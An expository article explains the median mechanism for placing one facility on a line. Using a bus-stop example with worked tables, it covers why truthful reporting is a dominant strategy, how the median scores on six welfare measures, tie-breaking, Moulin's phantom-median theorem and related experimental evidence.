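# The median mechanism for placing one facility on a line: truthful reporting and approximation guarantees

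## The problem: one facility, reported positions and six ways to score the result

The median mechanism is a rule for placing one shared facility on a line. Everyone who will use the facility reports a position, and the facility goes at the median report, which is the middle one when the reports are sorted. The usual example is a street getting a single bus stop, which every household would like at its own door.

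The line can be any scale, not only a street, and the facility is anything people share that has to sit at one point on it. Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, mentions setting a thermostat. A person's position is the temperature they would like, and the facility is the temperature the whole room gets. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, use a national income tax, with each voter's favourite rate somewhere between 0% and 50%.

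Suppose a street is one kilometre long, with positions running from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. Five households live at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80. The median is 0.20, and the midpoint between the two outermost households is 0.45. Either spot could be the better choice, depending on what the council wants the stop to achieve.

### Why the designer has to ask, and usually cannot charge

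The designer of the rule (here the council) does not know where the stop would suit people best. It may hold their addresses, but a household's favourite spot can depend on a workplace or a bad knee, and with a thermostat there is no address to look up. The designer therefore has to ask people what they prefer. In *Strategy-proof Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2016) describe a process in which the designer publishes the rule, the agents report, and the rule turns the reports into a location. People therefore know how their answers will count before they give them, and some may notice that a false answer would produce a location they prefer.

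Suppose the council announces that the stop will go at the midpoint between the two outermost reports. If everybody is truthful, the stop goes at 0.45 and the household at 0.80 walks 0.35. If that household reports 1.00 instead, the stop moves to 0.55 and its walk shrinks to 0.25. The household at 0.10 can respond by reporting 0, which pulls the stop back to 0.50, but both of the reports that determine the location are now false.

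Money can fix this. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that the midpoint rule becomes truthful if each agent pays the distance between where the facility goes with their report and where it would go without it. Without the household at 0.80, the outermost reports are 0.10 and 0.60 and the midpoint is 0.35. A truthful report from that household therefore moves the stop by 0.10 and costs 0.10. A report of 1.00 moves it by 0.20 and costs 0.20. The lie saves 0.10 of walking and adds 0.10 to the bill, so the household has nothing to gain from it. (The scheme does assume that the council can put a price on walking that holds for everybody.)

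Often, though, the designer can't charge anyone. Procaccia and Tennenholtz cite *Mechanism Design without Money* (Schummer and Vohra, 2007), which describes ethical obstacles to payments in political decisions and legal ones in organ donation. Procaccia and Tennenholtz add that payments on the internet run into security and banking problems. A council could in principle charge households for their influence on where a bus stop goes, but it is very unlikely to do so. Without money, the designer has to look for a rule under which nobody gains by lying, and may have to accept a location that is not the best one.

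### Agents, rules and truthfulness

An *agent* is a person who has a true position on the line and reports a position, which may be false. Each household on the street counts as one agent. A *profile* is the list of all the agents' positions. A *mechanism*, or rule, is a fixed procedure that turns the reported positions into a facility location. If an agent's true position is x and the facility goes at y, the agent's cost is the distance |x − y|. If a rule picks the location by lottery, the cost is the expected distance.

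Agents with such costs have *single-peaked preferences*: each has one best point, the peak, and likes a location less the further it is from the peak on either side. *One-dimensional mechanism design* (Moulin, 2017) uses a more general definition, which requires only that a person's liking rise strictly up to the peak and fall strictly after it. The two slopes need not match. Someone who wants 20 degrees and hates the cold may prefer 23 to 19, even though 19 is nearer to 20, and still have single-peaked preferences. A person who would enjoy either 18 or 24 but can't stand 21 has two peaks, so their preferences are not single-peaked. The median's truthfulness requires only single-peaked preferences, but all the scores below require actual distances.

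A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no agent can bring the facility closer to their true position by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, write f for the mechanism, r for the list of the other agents' reports and x′ for a false report. Then f is strategyproof if

|x − f(x, r)| ≤ |x − f(x′, r)|

for every agent and every choice of x, x′ and r. The midpoint rule fails, and the single lie told from 0.80 is enough to show it. The condition is demanding because it has to hold on every profile. It also asks very little of the agents: nobody needs to guess what the neighbours will report, since the truth is a best answer even to neighbours who lie.

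A mechanism is *group strategyproof* if no group of agents can all gain by misreporting together. A stricter version also rules out joint lies that help some members and harm none. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the weaker version, arguing that without side payments, an agent who gains nothing has no incentive to join in. That is reasonable for strangers, but neighbours sometimes lie as a favour, so a designer who expects a close-knit group may care which version holds.

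### Six measures

Truthfulness concerns the agents' incentives, not the quality of the location, for which at least six measures are in use. In what follows, d is an agent's distance to the facility.

*Total distance* is the sum of the agents' distances to the facility, and *maximum distance* is the largest of them. Lower is better for both. Much of the literature calls them social cost and maximum cost. Both can be used on a line without endpoints. Procaccia and Tennenholtz work on the whole real line and note that their results also hold on an interval.

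The other four measures, as defined here, require a line with endpoints. All positions must lie between 0 and 1, and a scale from a to b converts to that range by subtracting a and dividing by b − a. On a thermostat that runs from 16 to 24 degrees, a preferred temperature of 18 becomes 0.25. Walsh defends this restriction on practical grounds, since a boiler has a limited range and a river's water treatment plant must be somewhere along the river. Endpoints also limit how far someone can exaggerate by misreporting their position.

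An agent's *utility* is 1 − d. *Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of the utilities and *egalitarian welfare* is the smallest of them. On an unbounded line, 1 − d could be arbitrarily negative, so ratios between welfare scores would be meaningless.

*Satisfaction*, which Mei and colleagues call the happiness factor, compares an agent's distance d from the facility with m, the greatest distance that agent could face on the interval. For an agent at x, m is the distance to the farther end, max(x, 1 − x), and satisfaction is 1 − d/m. *Social satisfaction* is the sum over all agents, and *minimum satisfaction* is the smallest value. If the facility is 0.25 away, an agent at 0.50 has a satisfaction of 0.50 because m is 0.50, while an agent at 0 has a satisfaction of 0.75 because m is 1.

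Wang, Fang and Liu (2025), in *Facility Location Games for Multi-Location Agents with Satisfaction*, justify scoring a walk this way by how people perceive distance. People in a city centre have most of what they need close by, so a trip to the suburbs seems long to them, while suburban residents travel such distances all the time. Mei and colleagues argue more abstractly that the best outcome an agent can hope for depends on where the agent is. That is true of a facility people want far away, such as a waste plant. With a bus stop, everyone's best outcome is a distance of zero, and only the worst outcome varies with position. It is debatable whether the rescaling is fair, because it gives extra weight to each metre walked by people who live centrally, whose worst cases are already shorter.

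This rescaling does not change an agent's preferences. Utility and satisfaction both fall as the agent's distance from the facility grows, and m depends on the agent's true position, which a false report cannot change. A lie that reduces the agent's distance therefore also raises its utility and satisfaction, so the same definition of strategyproofness applies to all six measures.

### Scoring two locations

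Here is how the five households fare with the stop at the median and at the midpoint.

| Household | Greatest possible distance | Distance to 0.20 | Satisfaction at 0.20 | Distance to 0.45 | Satisfaction at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
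| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Adding up the columns, or picking out the worst entry, gives the six scores.

| Measure | Formula | Better if | Stop at 0.20 | Stop at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | sum of d | lower | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Maximum distance | largest d | lower | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Utilitarian welfare | sum of (1 − d) | higher | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| Egalitarian welfare | smallest (1 − d) | higher | 0.40 | 0.65 |
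| Social satisfaction | sum of (1 − d/m) | higher | 3.41 | 3.26 |
| Minimum satisfaction | smallest (1 − d/m) | higher | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The median scores better on the three sums, and the midpoint scores better on the three worst-case measures. Moving the stop from 0.20 to 0.45 adds 0.25 to the walk for each of the three households on the left and cuts 0.25 from the walk for each of the two on the right. In a sum, the three losses outweigh the two equal gains. But the longest walk falls from 600 metres to 350, and a council that worries about the frailest resident might well think that worth an extra 250 metres for people who live close to the stop anyway. The choice depends on what the council wants to achieve, which calculation can't settle.

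With five agents, utilitarian welfare is 5 minus total distance, and egalitarian welfare is 1 minus maximum distance. Each welfare measure therefore ranks locations from best to worst in the same order as the corresponding distance measure, but the ratios between locations differ. The midpoint's total distance is 1.40/1.15, or about 1.22, times the median's, while the median's utilitarian welfare is only 3.85/3.60, or about 1.07, times the midpoint's.

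The welfare figures also depend on where the street ends, so anyone who quotes a welfare ratio should be able to justify the choice of endpoints. Suppose the council counts the street as two kilometres long, with nobody living in the far half. Nobody's walk changes, but every distance is now half as large a share of the interval. Egalitarian welfare becomes 0.70 at the median and 0.825 at the midpoint. The midpoint is now about 1.18 times as good as the median on this measure, down from about 1.63 times.

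Satisfaction can also change the ranking of locations. With the stop at 0.45, the households at 0.10 and 0.80 both walk 0.35, but their satisfactions are 0.61 and 0.56 because the household at 0.80 has a smaller worst-case distance. The minimum satisfaction is highest with the stop at about 0.47, where both households score 0.59.

### From one street to a guarantee

The designer commits to a rule before any reports come in, so a comparison on a single street is little evidence of how good the rule is. The *approximation ratio* therefore measures the worst case. It compares the rule's score on each profile with the optimum, which is the best score any location could achieve for someone who knew all the true positions. For a measure where lower is better, the comparison is the rule's score divided by the optimum; where higher is better, it is the optimum divided by the rule's score. The approximation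 ratio is the largest value of this quotient over all profiles, or the limit that the values approach if no profile gives a largest value. It is never below 1, and a ratio of 1 means that the rule is always optimal on that measure.

This measure is pessimistic, because a single unusual profile can determine the ratio of a rule that does well on every profile that occurs in practice. But the guarantee holds without any assumption about where people are likely to be.

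### Where the ideas come from

The median came into this subject through voting. The economist Duncan Black studied committees whose members have single-peaked preferences. As Moulin recounts, Black observed in 1948 that majority voting then ranks the options consistently, with the median peak as the winner. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson noted in 1961 that choosing the median peak also gives voters no reason to misreport. They conjectured that no voting rule could remove the incentive to misreport for preferences of every kind. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s, with exceptions for dictatorships and votes between two options. Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones avoids that impossibility. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) worked out which rules that ask each agent only for the peak are strategyproof.

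Economists in this tradition mostly judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as Pareto efficiency, which holds if no other location would be at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, first in a 2009 conference paper and then in the 2013 journal article, instead measured how much of the optimum a designer gives up by requiring truthful reports without payments. Computer scientists had long used approximation ratios, but mainly for problems whose best solution takes too long to compute. Here the computation is trivial (the midpoint takes one addition and one division), so any loss comes from requiring truthfulness. In their survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) describe measuring that loss as one of the field's main tasks.

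The first two measures were total and maximum distance. Mei and colleagues introduced social satisfaction in 2016, and the journal version of their work, *Facility location games with distinct desires* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2019), added the aim of raising the smallest happiness factor. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (Walsh, 2020) then studies all six measures together when the facility can stand only on certain sites. The satisfaction measures are still in use, and Wang and colleagues extend them to agents who each care about several locations.

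## How to run the median mechanism, and why lying does not pay

To run the median mechanism, the designer collects one report from each agent, sorts the reports from left to right and places the facility at the middle one. If the number of reports n is odd, the middle one is in position (n + 1)/2. For the five households, that is the third report, 0.20.

Identical reports each count separately. If the reports are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80, the median is 0.20. Removing the duplicates would leave 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80 and put the stop at 0.60, although three of the five households want it at 0.20.

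The council needs only a position from each household. It doesn't have to ask how much anyone minds walking or screen out absurd reports. A report far beyond the right-hand end of the street has the same effect as a report of 1.00, because each counts as one report on the right.

### When the number of reports is even

When the number of reports n is even, there are two middle reports, at positions n/2 and n/2 + 1. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lets the median rule return both, but a council building one stop has to choose one. Procaccia and Tennenholtz choose the left one. Always choosing the right-hand one works just as well.

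If the household at 0.20 moves away, the remaining reports are 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.80. The stop goes at 0.15 if the council uses the left middle report and at 0.60 if it uses the right one, so the council should choose which one to use before it sees any reports.

Some other tie-breaking rules also give households no reason to lie. In *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (2015), the designer chooses a point without looking at the reports, and the facility goes as close to that point as possible while staying between the two middle reports. If the chosen point is 0.50, the stop for the four households goes at 0.50. The chosen point works like a fifth report filed by the council, called a phantom. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) mentions Duncan Black's solution for committees, which was to let one member break the tie. Here,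 that amounts to counting one household's report twice.

A household can gain by lying if the mechanism averages the two middle reports, which is how statistics textbooks and spreadsheets compute the median of an even list. Take two households at 0.20 and 0.60. The average is 0.40, so the household at 0.60 walks 0.20. If it reports 1.00 instead, the average becomes 0.60 and it doesn't have to walk at all. With more households, the other reports limit how far one household can move the stop, but it can still gain by lying. For the four households above, the average of the middle reports is 0.375, and the household at 0.60 can raise it to 0.475 by reporting 0.80 or more.

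A tie-break that always picks one of the two middle reports can still give people a reason to lie if the choice between them depends on what people report. Suppose the council picks whichever middle report is nearer to the average of all the reports. When the four households report truthfully, the average is 0.4125 and the stop goes at 0.60. If the household at 0.15 instead reports 0.31, the average rises to 0.4525. The nearer middle report is then 0.31, so the stop moves there and the household's walk falls from 0.45 to 0.16.

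### Why no single agent can gain

Suppose one agent considers lying while everyone else's reports stay fixed, whether or not they are true. Let m be the facility's location if that agent is truthful. *Mechanism Design for Congested Facility Location* (2024) proves in three cases that lying doesn't help the agent.

If the agent is at m, the facility is already at the agent's favourite spot, and no report can improve on that.

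If the agent is to the right of m, any report to the right of m leaves the median unchanged. A report to the left of m can move the facility only to the left, away from the agent. On the street, for example, three of the five reports are at or to the left of 0.20, and none of them comes from the household at 0.60. Those three stay in the list whatever that household reports, so the median, which is the third-smallest report, cannot be above 0.20.

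An agent to the left of m faces the mirror image. Nothing it reports can bring the facility to the left of m.

Here is what the household at 0.60 can achieve with various reports.

| Report | Sorted list | Stop | Walk from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 (true) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
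| 0.18 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The same counting argument works for any rule that always picks the k-th smallest report, for some fixed k. At least k reports are at or to the left of the facility, and an agent on the right made none of them. At least n − k + 1 are at or to the right, and an agent on the left made none of those. So the rule is truthful for every k, from the leftmost report to the rightmost, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) also notes. This includes both the left and the right tie-break for an even number of agents.

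There is a second proof, which I find explains more about why the median works.

When everyone else's reports are fixed, one agent can move the facility only within an interval. For the household at 0.60, this interval runs from 0.15 to 0.20, the two middle reports among the other four households. Weymark calls the set of reachable locations an option set, and shows that an agent's favourite point in an interval is the median of the interval's two ends and the agent's peak. The median mechanism chooses this point using the agent's reported peak. A truthful report therefore gives the agent the best location within reach, while a false report gives the best location for someone with a different peak. The household at 0.20 can move the facility anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60, and a truthful report places it at the household's own location.

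The table also shows that someone at 0.60 on this street can falsely report 1.00 without ending up farther from the stop. But if the other four had reported 0.10, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.90, that lie would have moved the stop from 0.60 to 0.70. For every false report, there is some set of reports from the others that would leave the liar farther from the stop than telling the truth, and no set that would leave the liar closer. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, therefore describe truth-telling as the unique weakly dominant strategy.

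Strategyproofness doesn't rule out every bad combination of reports. If all five households report 0.90, the stop goes at 0.90, and no household can move it by changing only its own report. So no household gains by switching to the truth, even though they would all prefer a stop further left.

### The proof needs only single-peaked preferences

The proof never compares a location on an agent's left with one on its right, because a false report either leaves the facility where it was or moves it farther from the agent on the same side. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) uses this property, usually called uncompromisingness, as its definition of strategyproofness. A rule must also have this property to be truthful for all single-peaked preferences. If a lie could move the facility back towards the agent, or past the agent to the other side, somebody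 with that peak and suitable preferences would want to tell it.

The proof also covers agents who weigh left and right differently. Suppose the street is steep and the household at 0.60 minds each metre to its right twice as much as each metre to its left. It would rather have a stop 0.30 to its left than one 0.20 to its right. But it still prefers a stop at 0.20 to one at 0.15, and no report it could make would move the stop closer to it than 0.20.

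The council therefore doesn't need to know how anyone trades off the two directions, and it doesn't need a common price for walking, which the payment scheme for the midpoint rule required. The same proof holds whichever of the six measures the council uses. The council could even change the measure after the reports are in, as long as it keeps the rule.

### Groups

A group of neighbours who coordinate their lies cannot move the facility without making at least one member's walk longer. Suppose everyone outside the group keeps their report and the group's lies move the facility to the right of m. When the group was honest, at least k reports were at or to the left of m, where k is the place in the list that the rule picks. The facility can move right only if one of the agents who made those reports now reports a position to the right of m. That agent belongs to the group and lives at or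 to the left of m, so their walk is now longer. The same argument with left and right swapped covers a move to the left.

Every joint lie that moves the facility thus hurts at least one of the liars. This proves that the median is group strategyproof. It also proves the stronger property that no group can misreport so that some member gains and none loses. Procaccia and Tennenholtz warn that some of their other results fail under this stronger definition. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, note more generally that when all preferences are single-peaked, the stronger property holds for every strategyproof rule that uses no lottery and can place the facility at any location.

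On the street, the households at 0.60 and 0.80 would like the stop further right, but they need help from someone on the left. If the household at 0.20 reports 0.60, the stop moves to 0.60. The two households on the right each save 0.40, but the helper's walk grows from 0 to 0.40. Since the two save 0.80 between them, they could compensate the helper and still be better off, so the guarantee depends on nobody paying for reports.

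The stronger property also depends on everybody caring where the facility goes. Suppose the household at 0.20 never takes the bus and reported its own address out of habit. It can report 0.60 instead and lose nothing, while two neighbours gain, so the stronger property fails. The weaker one still holds because the helper gains nothing. De and colleagues studied agents who are indifferent between all locations. They proved that with three or more agents, only one family of rules can place the facility at any location and also prevent such favours between pairs. Each of these rules has a fixed target and places the facility there if the target lies between the outermost peaks, and otherwise at the peak nearest to it. If nobody cares, the rule uses a default location. This is a good argument against the median for a street where many residents are indifferent, though a council might let such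 residents abstain and rely on them to do so.

### Rules that reward exaggeration

Under the midpoint rule, any household can become the outermost one by reporting a false location. The household at 0.60 could therefore have told the same lie as the one at 0.80, reporting 1.00 to move the stop from 0.45 to 0.55.

The mean of the reports is a more appealing rule because it takes account of everybody, but it also rewards exaggeration. Francis Galton, as quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, complained that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in "proportion to their crankiness". For the five households, the mean is 0.37. If the household at 0.80 reports 1.00, the mean rises to 0.41 and that household's walk falls from 0.43 to 0.39. The gain is smaller than under the midpoint rule because each report has a weight of one fifth instead of one half. With 500 households, the same exaggeration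 would move the stop by 40 centimetres. But there is no penalty for lying, so everyone who isn't exactly at the mean still has a reason to do it.

In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) worked out how far agents would exaggerate by looking for sets of reports that no group could change to the benefit of all its members. Under the mean, agents to the left of the outcome report 0 and agents to the right report 1. The five households would report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which would put the stop at 0.40. This is close to the mean of their true locations, 0.37, even though every household misreports.

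A common remedy is to drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. For the households, this puts the stop at about 0.32, and the household at 0.80 can no longer gain by reporting 1.00, because its report is dropped either way. The household at 0.60 can still gain by reporting 1.00, because the report of 0.80 then replaces its own in the average and the stop moves to about 0.38. Louis and colleagues found that agents polarise under this rule as well, and that the incentive disappears only when trimming leaves a single report, which is the median.

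They tested this on 135 students in groups of five, with 45 students each under the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. Each student had a position between 1 and 100 and earned more the closer the group's choice came to it. Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at either end of the scale. On average, the group's choice differed from what honest votes would have produced by 8.45 points under the mean, 9.41 under the trimmed mean and 2.30 under the median. The students could see one another's positions and votes, which made it easy to work out a profitable lie, so the difference between the rules may be smaller where people know less.

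Evidence from ski judging is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, compared 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe competitions before and after the sport began to drop the highest and lowest score. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's events, and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards the differences were −0.10 and 0.21, and the favouritism was mostly insignificant. But the official results name the judges and mark the dropped scores, so a biased judge risks looking biased in public. A household filling in a council form doesn't face that risk, so the laboratory result seems the better guide for a bus stop.

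Some people misreport even under a median rule. In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, groups of five divided a budget between three projects under an adapted median rule. In the two set-ups where one voter held the median position on every project, that voter mostly reported truthfully, while the others often submitted false reports that did them no harm. This task differs from choosing a point on a line, and the adapted rule isn't fully strategyproof. Still, a council that runs the median should be wary of reusing the reports as a survey of people's preferred locations, because many reports can be false even when the chosen location is right.

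### Truthful rules can be bad rules

The proofs above don't use total distance or any other score, and a truthful rule can score badly. A rule that ignores the reports and always puts the stop at 0.90 is truthful, but it gives the five households a total distance of 2.65, against 1.15 for the median. Placing the stop at the leftmost report is also truthful, and gives a total distance of 1.35 and a longest walk of 0.70. The midpoint rule minimizes the longest walk if everyone reports honestly, but it gives people a reason to lie.

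In *Mechanism Design w/o Money*, Shah teaches that the designer first sets a goal, then checks whether a strategyproof rule can achieve it. If none can, the designer looks for the strategyproof rule with the best approximation ratio. Statisticians face a similar problem when they collect data from people who want to influence the estimate. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) note that the sample median is truthful and the sample mean is not, then ask whether the median is the best truthful estimator of a population's mean.

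A manipulable rule can still outperform a truthful one after everybody has lied. If the households exaggerate as far as they can under the midpoint rule, the outermost reports are 0 and 1, so the stop goes at 0.50. The longest walk is then 0.40, compared with 0.35 with honest reports under the same rule and 0.60 under the median rule.

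## The other truthful rules to choose from

A council that wants honest reports doesn't have to put the stop at the median report. Moulin showed in 1980 that, leaving lotteries aside, every truthful rule that meets two basic standards picks the median of the agents' reports and some fixed points added by the designer. These fixed points are called phantoms. The fifth report that the council filed to break a tie among four households is an example.

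### Moulin's theorem

A rule is *anonymous* if the facility's location depends only on the reports and not on who made them. Two households could then swap reports without moving the stop.

The other standard is *Pareto efficiency*, which requires that no other location would help somebody without hurting anybody. On a line, this means that the facility must be between the leftmost and rightmost reports. Moving a facility towards this range from outside helps everyone, while any move from a point within the range takes the facility farther from either the leftmost or the rightmost agent.

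Moulin's theorem says that when n agents have single-peaked preferences, a rule is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof if and only if it always places the facility at

median(x₁, …, xₙ, p₁, …, pₙ₋₁),

where x₁ to xₙ are the reports and p₁ to pₙ₋₁ are fixed points, the phantoms, numbered from left to right. Phantoms can share a location, and they can sit at the ends of the line. The list has 2n − 1 entries, an odd number, so there is always a single middle entry, the n-th smallest.

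Moulin assumed that agents report only their peaks. Weymark shows that the theorem holds without this assumption, because the outcome of a truthful and efficient rule cannot depend on anything else agents report about their preferences.

Each of the three properties excludes a rule that satisfies the other two. Always building at 0.90 is anonymous and truthful but not efficient. Always building wherever the household at 0.60 asks is truthful and efficient but not anonymous. The midpoint rule is anonymous and efficient but not truthful.

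### Why phantoms are safe, and why nothing else is

The proof that the median is truthful held everybody else's reports fixed, whether or not they were honest. A phantom is one more fixed report, so the same proof covers the longer list. The proof for groups also carries over if the phantoms are counted among the agents outside the group. The council must choose the phantoms before it sees any reports, because people could manipulate a phantom that depended on them.

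The rule is efficient because it has fewer phantoms than agents. At least n entries of the list lie at or to the left of the median, and at most n − 1 of them are phantoms, so at least one is an agent's report. The same argument applies to the entries at or to the right of the median.

To see why no other rule qualifies, suppose k agents report 1 and the other n − k report 0. In an anonymous rule the location depends only on k, so call it pₖ. Now take any other profile, and suppose the rule puts the facility at a point y that nobody reported. A truthful rule has to be uncompromising, meaning that an agent to the right of y can switch to reporting 1, and an agent to the left can switch to 0, without moving the facility. Once every agent has switched, all the reports are 0 or 1 and the facility is still at y, so y is one of the points pₖ.

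If some agents report y, switching them all to 0 can only move the facility left, and switching them all to 1 can only move it right. So y lies between two of the points pₖ, and counting the entries on each side shows that y is the median of the combined list.

For five households, then, the council has only four numbers to choose, the phantoms. Each phantom is where the stop goes when a given number of households, from one to four, are at the right end of the street and the rest are at the left end. The second phantom, for example, is the stop's location when two households are at the right end and three are at the left. A council that finds phantoms too abstract could settle those four cases by discussion, as long as having more households at the right end never moves the stop left. By the theorem, these four choices determine the stop's location for every other profile.

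### Four rules on the same street

Here is where four sets of phantoms put the stop for households at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80.

| Rule | Phantoms | Stop | Total distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| Plain median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| MidOrNearest | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

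The *leftmost* rule places the facility at the smallest report. Four phantoms at 0 fill the first four places in the list of nine, so the median (the fifth entry) is the smallest report. Each phantom moved from 0 to 1 shifts the median to the next-larger report, until all four are at 1 and the median is the largest report.

In the plain median, equal numbers of phantoms at 0 and 1 cancel out. With four households there are three phantoms, which can't be split evenly. Walsh puts two at 0 and one at 1, which selects the left of the two middle reports, while one at 0 and two at 1 would select the right. If one phantom is at 0, one at 1 and the third at 0.50, the third is the council's tie-breaking point from the previous section.

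*MidOrNearest* places the facility at 1/2 if the reports lie on both sides of it, and otherwise at the report nearest to 1/2. It is easy to run without sorting, but the result depends little on how many people report each location. If four households were at 0.10 and one at 0.55, the stop would still go at 0.50. The same construction works with all the phantoms at any other fixed point, and this gives exactly the rules that De and colleagues singled out for streets where some residents don't care where the stop goes.

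The *evenly spaced* rule puts the phantoms at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, call it the Uniform Phantom mechanism and trace it to work by Jennings in 2010 and an independent discovery by Caragiannis and colleagues in 2016. When every household is at one end of the street or the other, the rule puts the facility at the average of their positions, so if two out of five are at the right end, it goes at 0.40. Aziz and colleagues base their account of proportional fairness on this property.

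The mean rule also leads to 0.40 once all five households have exaggerated as far as they can. Aziz and colleagues proved that the two rules match in this way at every equilibrium of the mean rule, meaning any set of reports where no agent can gain by changing only its own. The facility ends up exactly where the evenly spaced phantoms would put it with honest reports. A council that likes the mean because it takes account of everybody may therefore prefer the phantom rule, which gives the same result as strategic reporting under the mean without requiring households to work out how to lie.

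On this street the evenly spaced rule gives a smaller total distance than MidOrNearest and the same maximum distance, but that is weak evidence for preferring it. Four phantoms at 0.45 would lower the maximum distance to 0.35 by putting the stop exactly midway between the outermost households. The council could choose those positions only if it already knew where those households were, although a decent forecast of where people will be might justify moving the phantoms towards the predicted locations.

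### Dropping efficiency or anonymity

Without the efficiency requirement, the designer can use n + 1 phantoms instead of n − 1, and the facility always stays between the outermost phantoms. With five households, for example, placing all six phantoms at 0.90 fixes the stop there whatever the households report, because the phantoms outnumber them. Weymark proves that the rules with n + 1 phantoms are all the anonymous and truthful rules whose possible locations form an interval.

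A more sensible use of phantoms is to keep the stop off part of the street. Suppose the street has a blind bend to the left of 0.30. With three phantoms at 0.30 and three at 1, the stop goes at the median report or at 0.30, whichever is further right. For the five households, that is 0.30. The rule is inefficient only when everybody lives to the left of 0.30, because they would all prefer the stop a little further left.

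Giving up anonymity instead allows far more rules. Weymark's general formula has one number for every subset of the agents, which makes 32 for five households, and efficiency fixes only two of them. A council might want to use some of this freedom, for instance to count the report of a household with a wheelchair user three times and take the median of the resulting seven reports. If that household were the one at 0.60, the stop would move from 0.20 to 0.60, and still no household could gain by lying.

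### When people care only about distance

Moulin's theorem covers rules that are truthful for all single-peaked preferences, including those of someone who minds walking uphill more than downhill. But under all six measures, people are assumed to care only about distance. Truthfulness is easier to satisfy when fewer preferences are possible, so a rule could be truthful for these people and still be missing from Moulin's list.

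Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, worked out which additional rules are truthful when single-peaked preferences must also be symmetric. There are none that are both anonymous and efficient. Without the efficiency requirement, there are new rules in which the facility's location skips over some intervals of the line as the reports change.

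Suppose a bridge runs from 0.15 to 0.35, and the stop can be at either end but not on the bridge. The council builds at the median report, or at the nearer end of the bridge if the median falls on it. For the five households, the median is 0.20, so the stop goes at 0.15. If the household at 0.20 cares only about distance, it prefers this location, since 0.35 is three times as far away. But if it dislikes walking left so much that it prefers 0.35, it can report 0.30, which moves the median to 0.30 and the stop to 0.35. The rule is therefore truthful for people who care only about distance, but not for everyone with single-peaked preferences.

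Massó and Moreno de Barreda proved that every new anonymous rule takes a median with n + 1 phantoms, none of them inside a gap, and moves the facility to the nearer end of a gap whenever the median falls inside one. A median exactly halfway across needs a tie-break, which may depend on how many agents are on each side, provided that an agent who moves right never causes the facility to move left. With three agents and the plain median, there are six such tie-breaks for each gap.

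### Using the theorem to find limits

The theorem also makes it possible to prove that no rule of this kind can do better than a certain ratio, because one only has to consider where the phantoms could be, rather than every procedure for turning reports into a location.

With two agents there is a single phantom, a, and the facility goes at the median of the two reports and a. Suppose the agents are at 0 and a in one profile, and at a and 1 in another. In both profiles, a appears twice among the three values, so the facility goes at a, where one of the agents is. The designer can't avoid this by choosing a different a, because the two profiles change with it.

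Suppose the designer wants the facility halfway between the agents. With a at 0.30, the ideal locations for the two profiles are 0.15 and 0.65, so the rule misses by 0.15 and 0.35. Moving a to the right shrinks the second miss and enlarges the first. Both misses are 0.25 at a = 1/2, and no other phantom makes the larger miss smaller.

The same test works with approximation ratios. For a given measure, let r(a) be the ratio between its value with the facility at a and its optimal value when the agents are at 0 and a, and let s(a) be the same ratio when the agents are at a and 1. The rule's approximation ratio is at least the larger of r(a) and s(a). Minimizing this larger value over a gives a lower bound on the approximation ratio of every deterministic rule that is anonymous, efficient and truthful. Walsh derives bounds this way for several measures of fairness.

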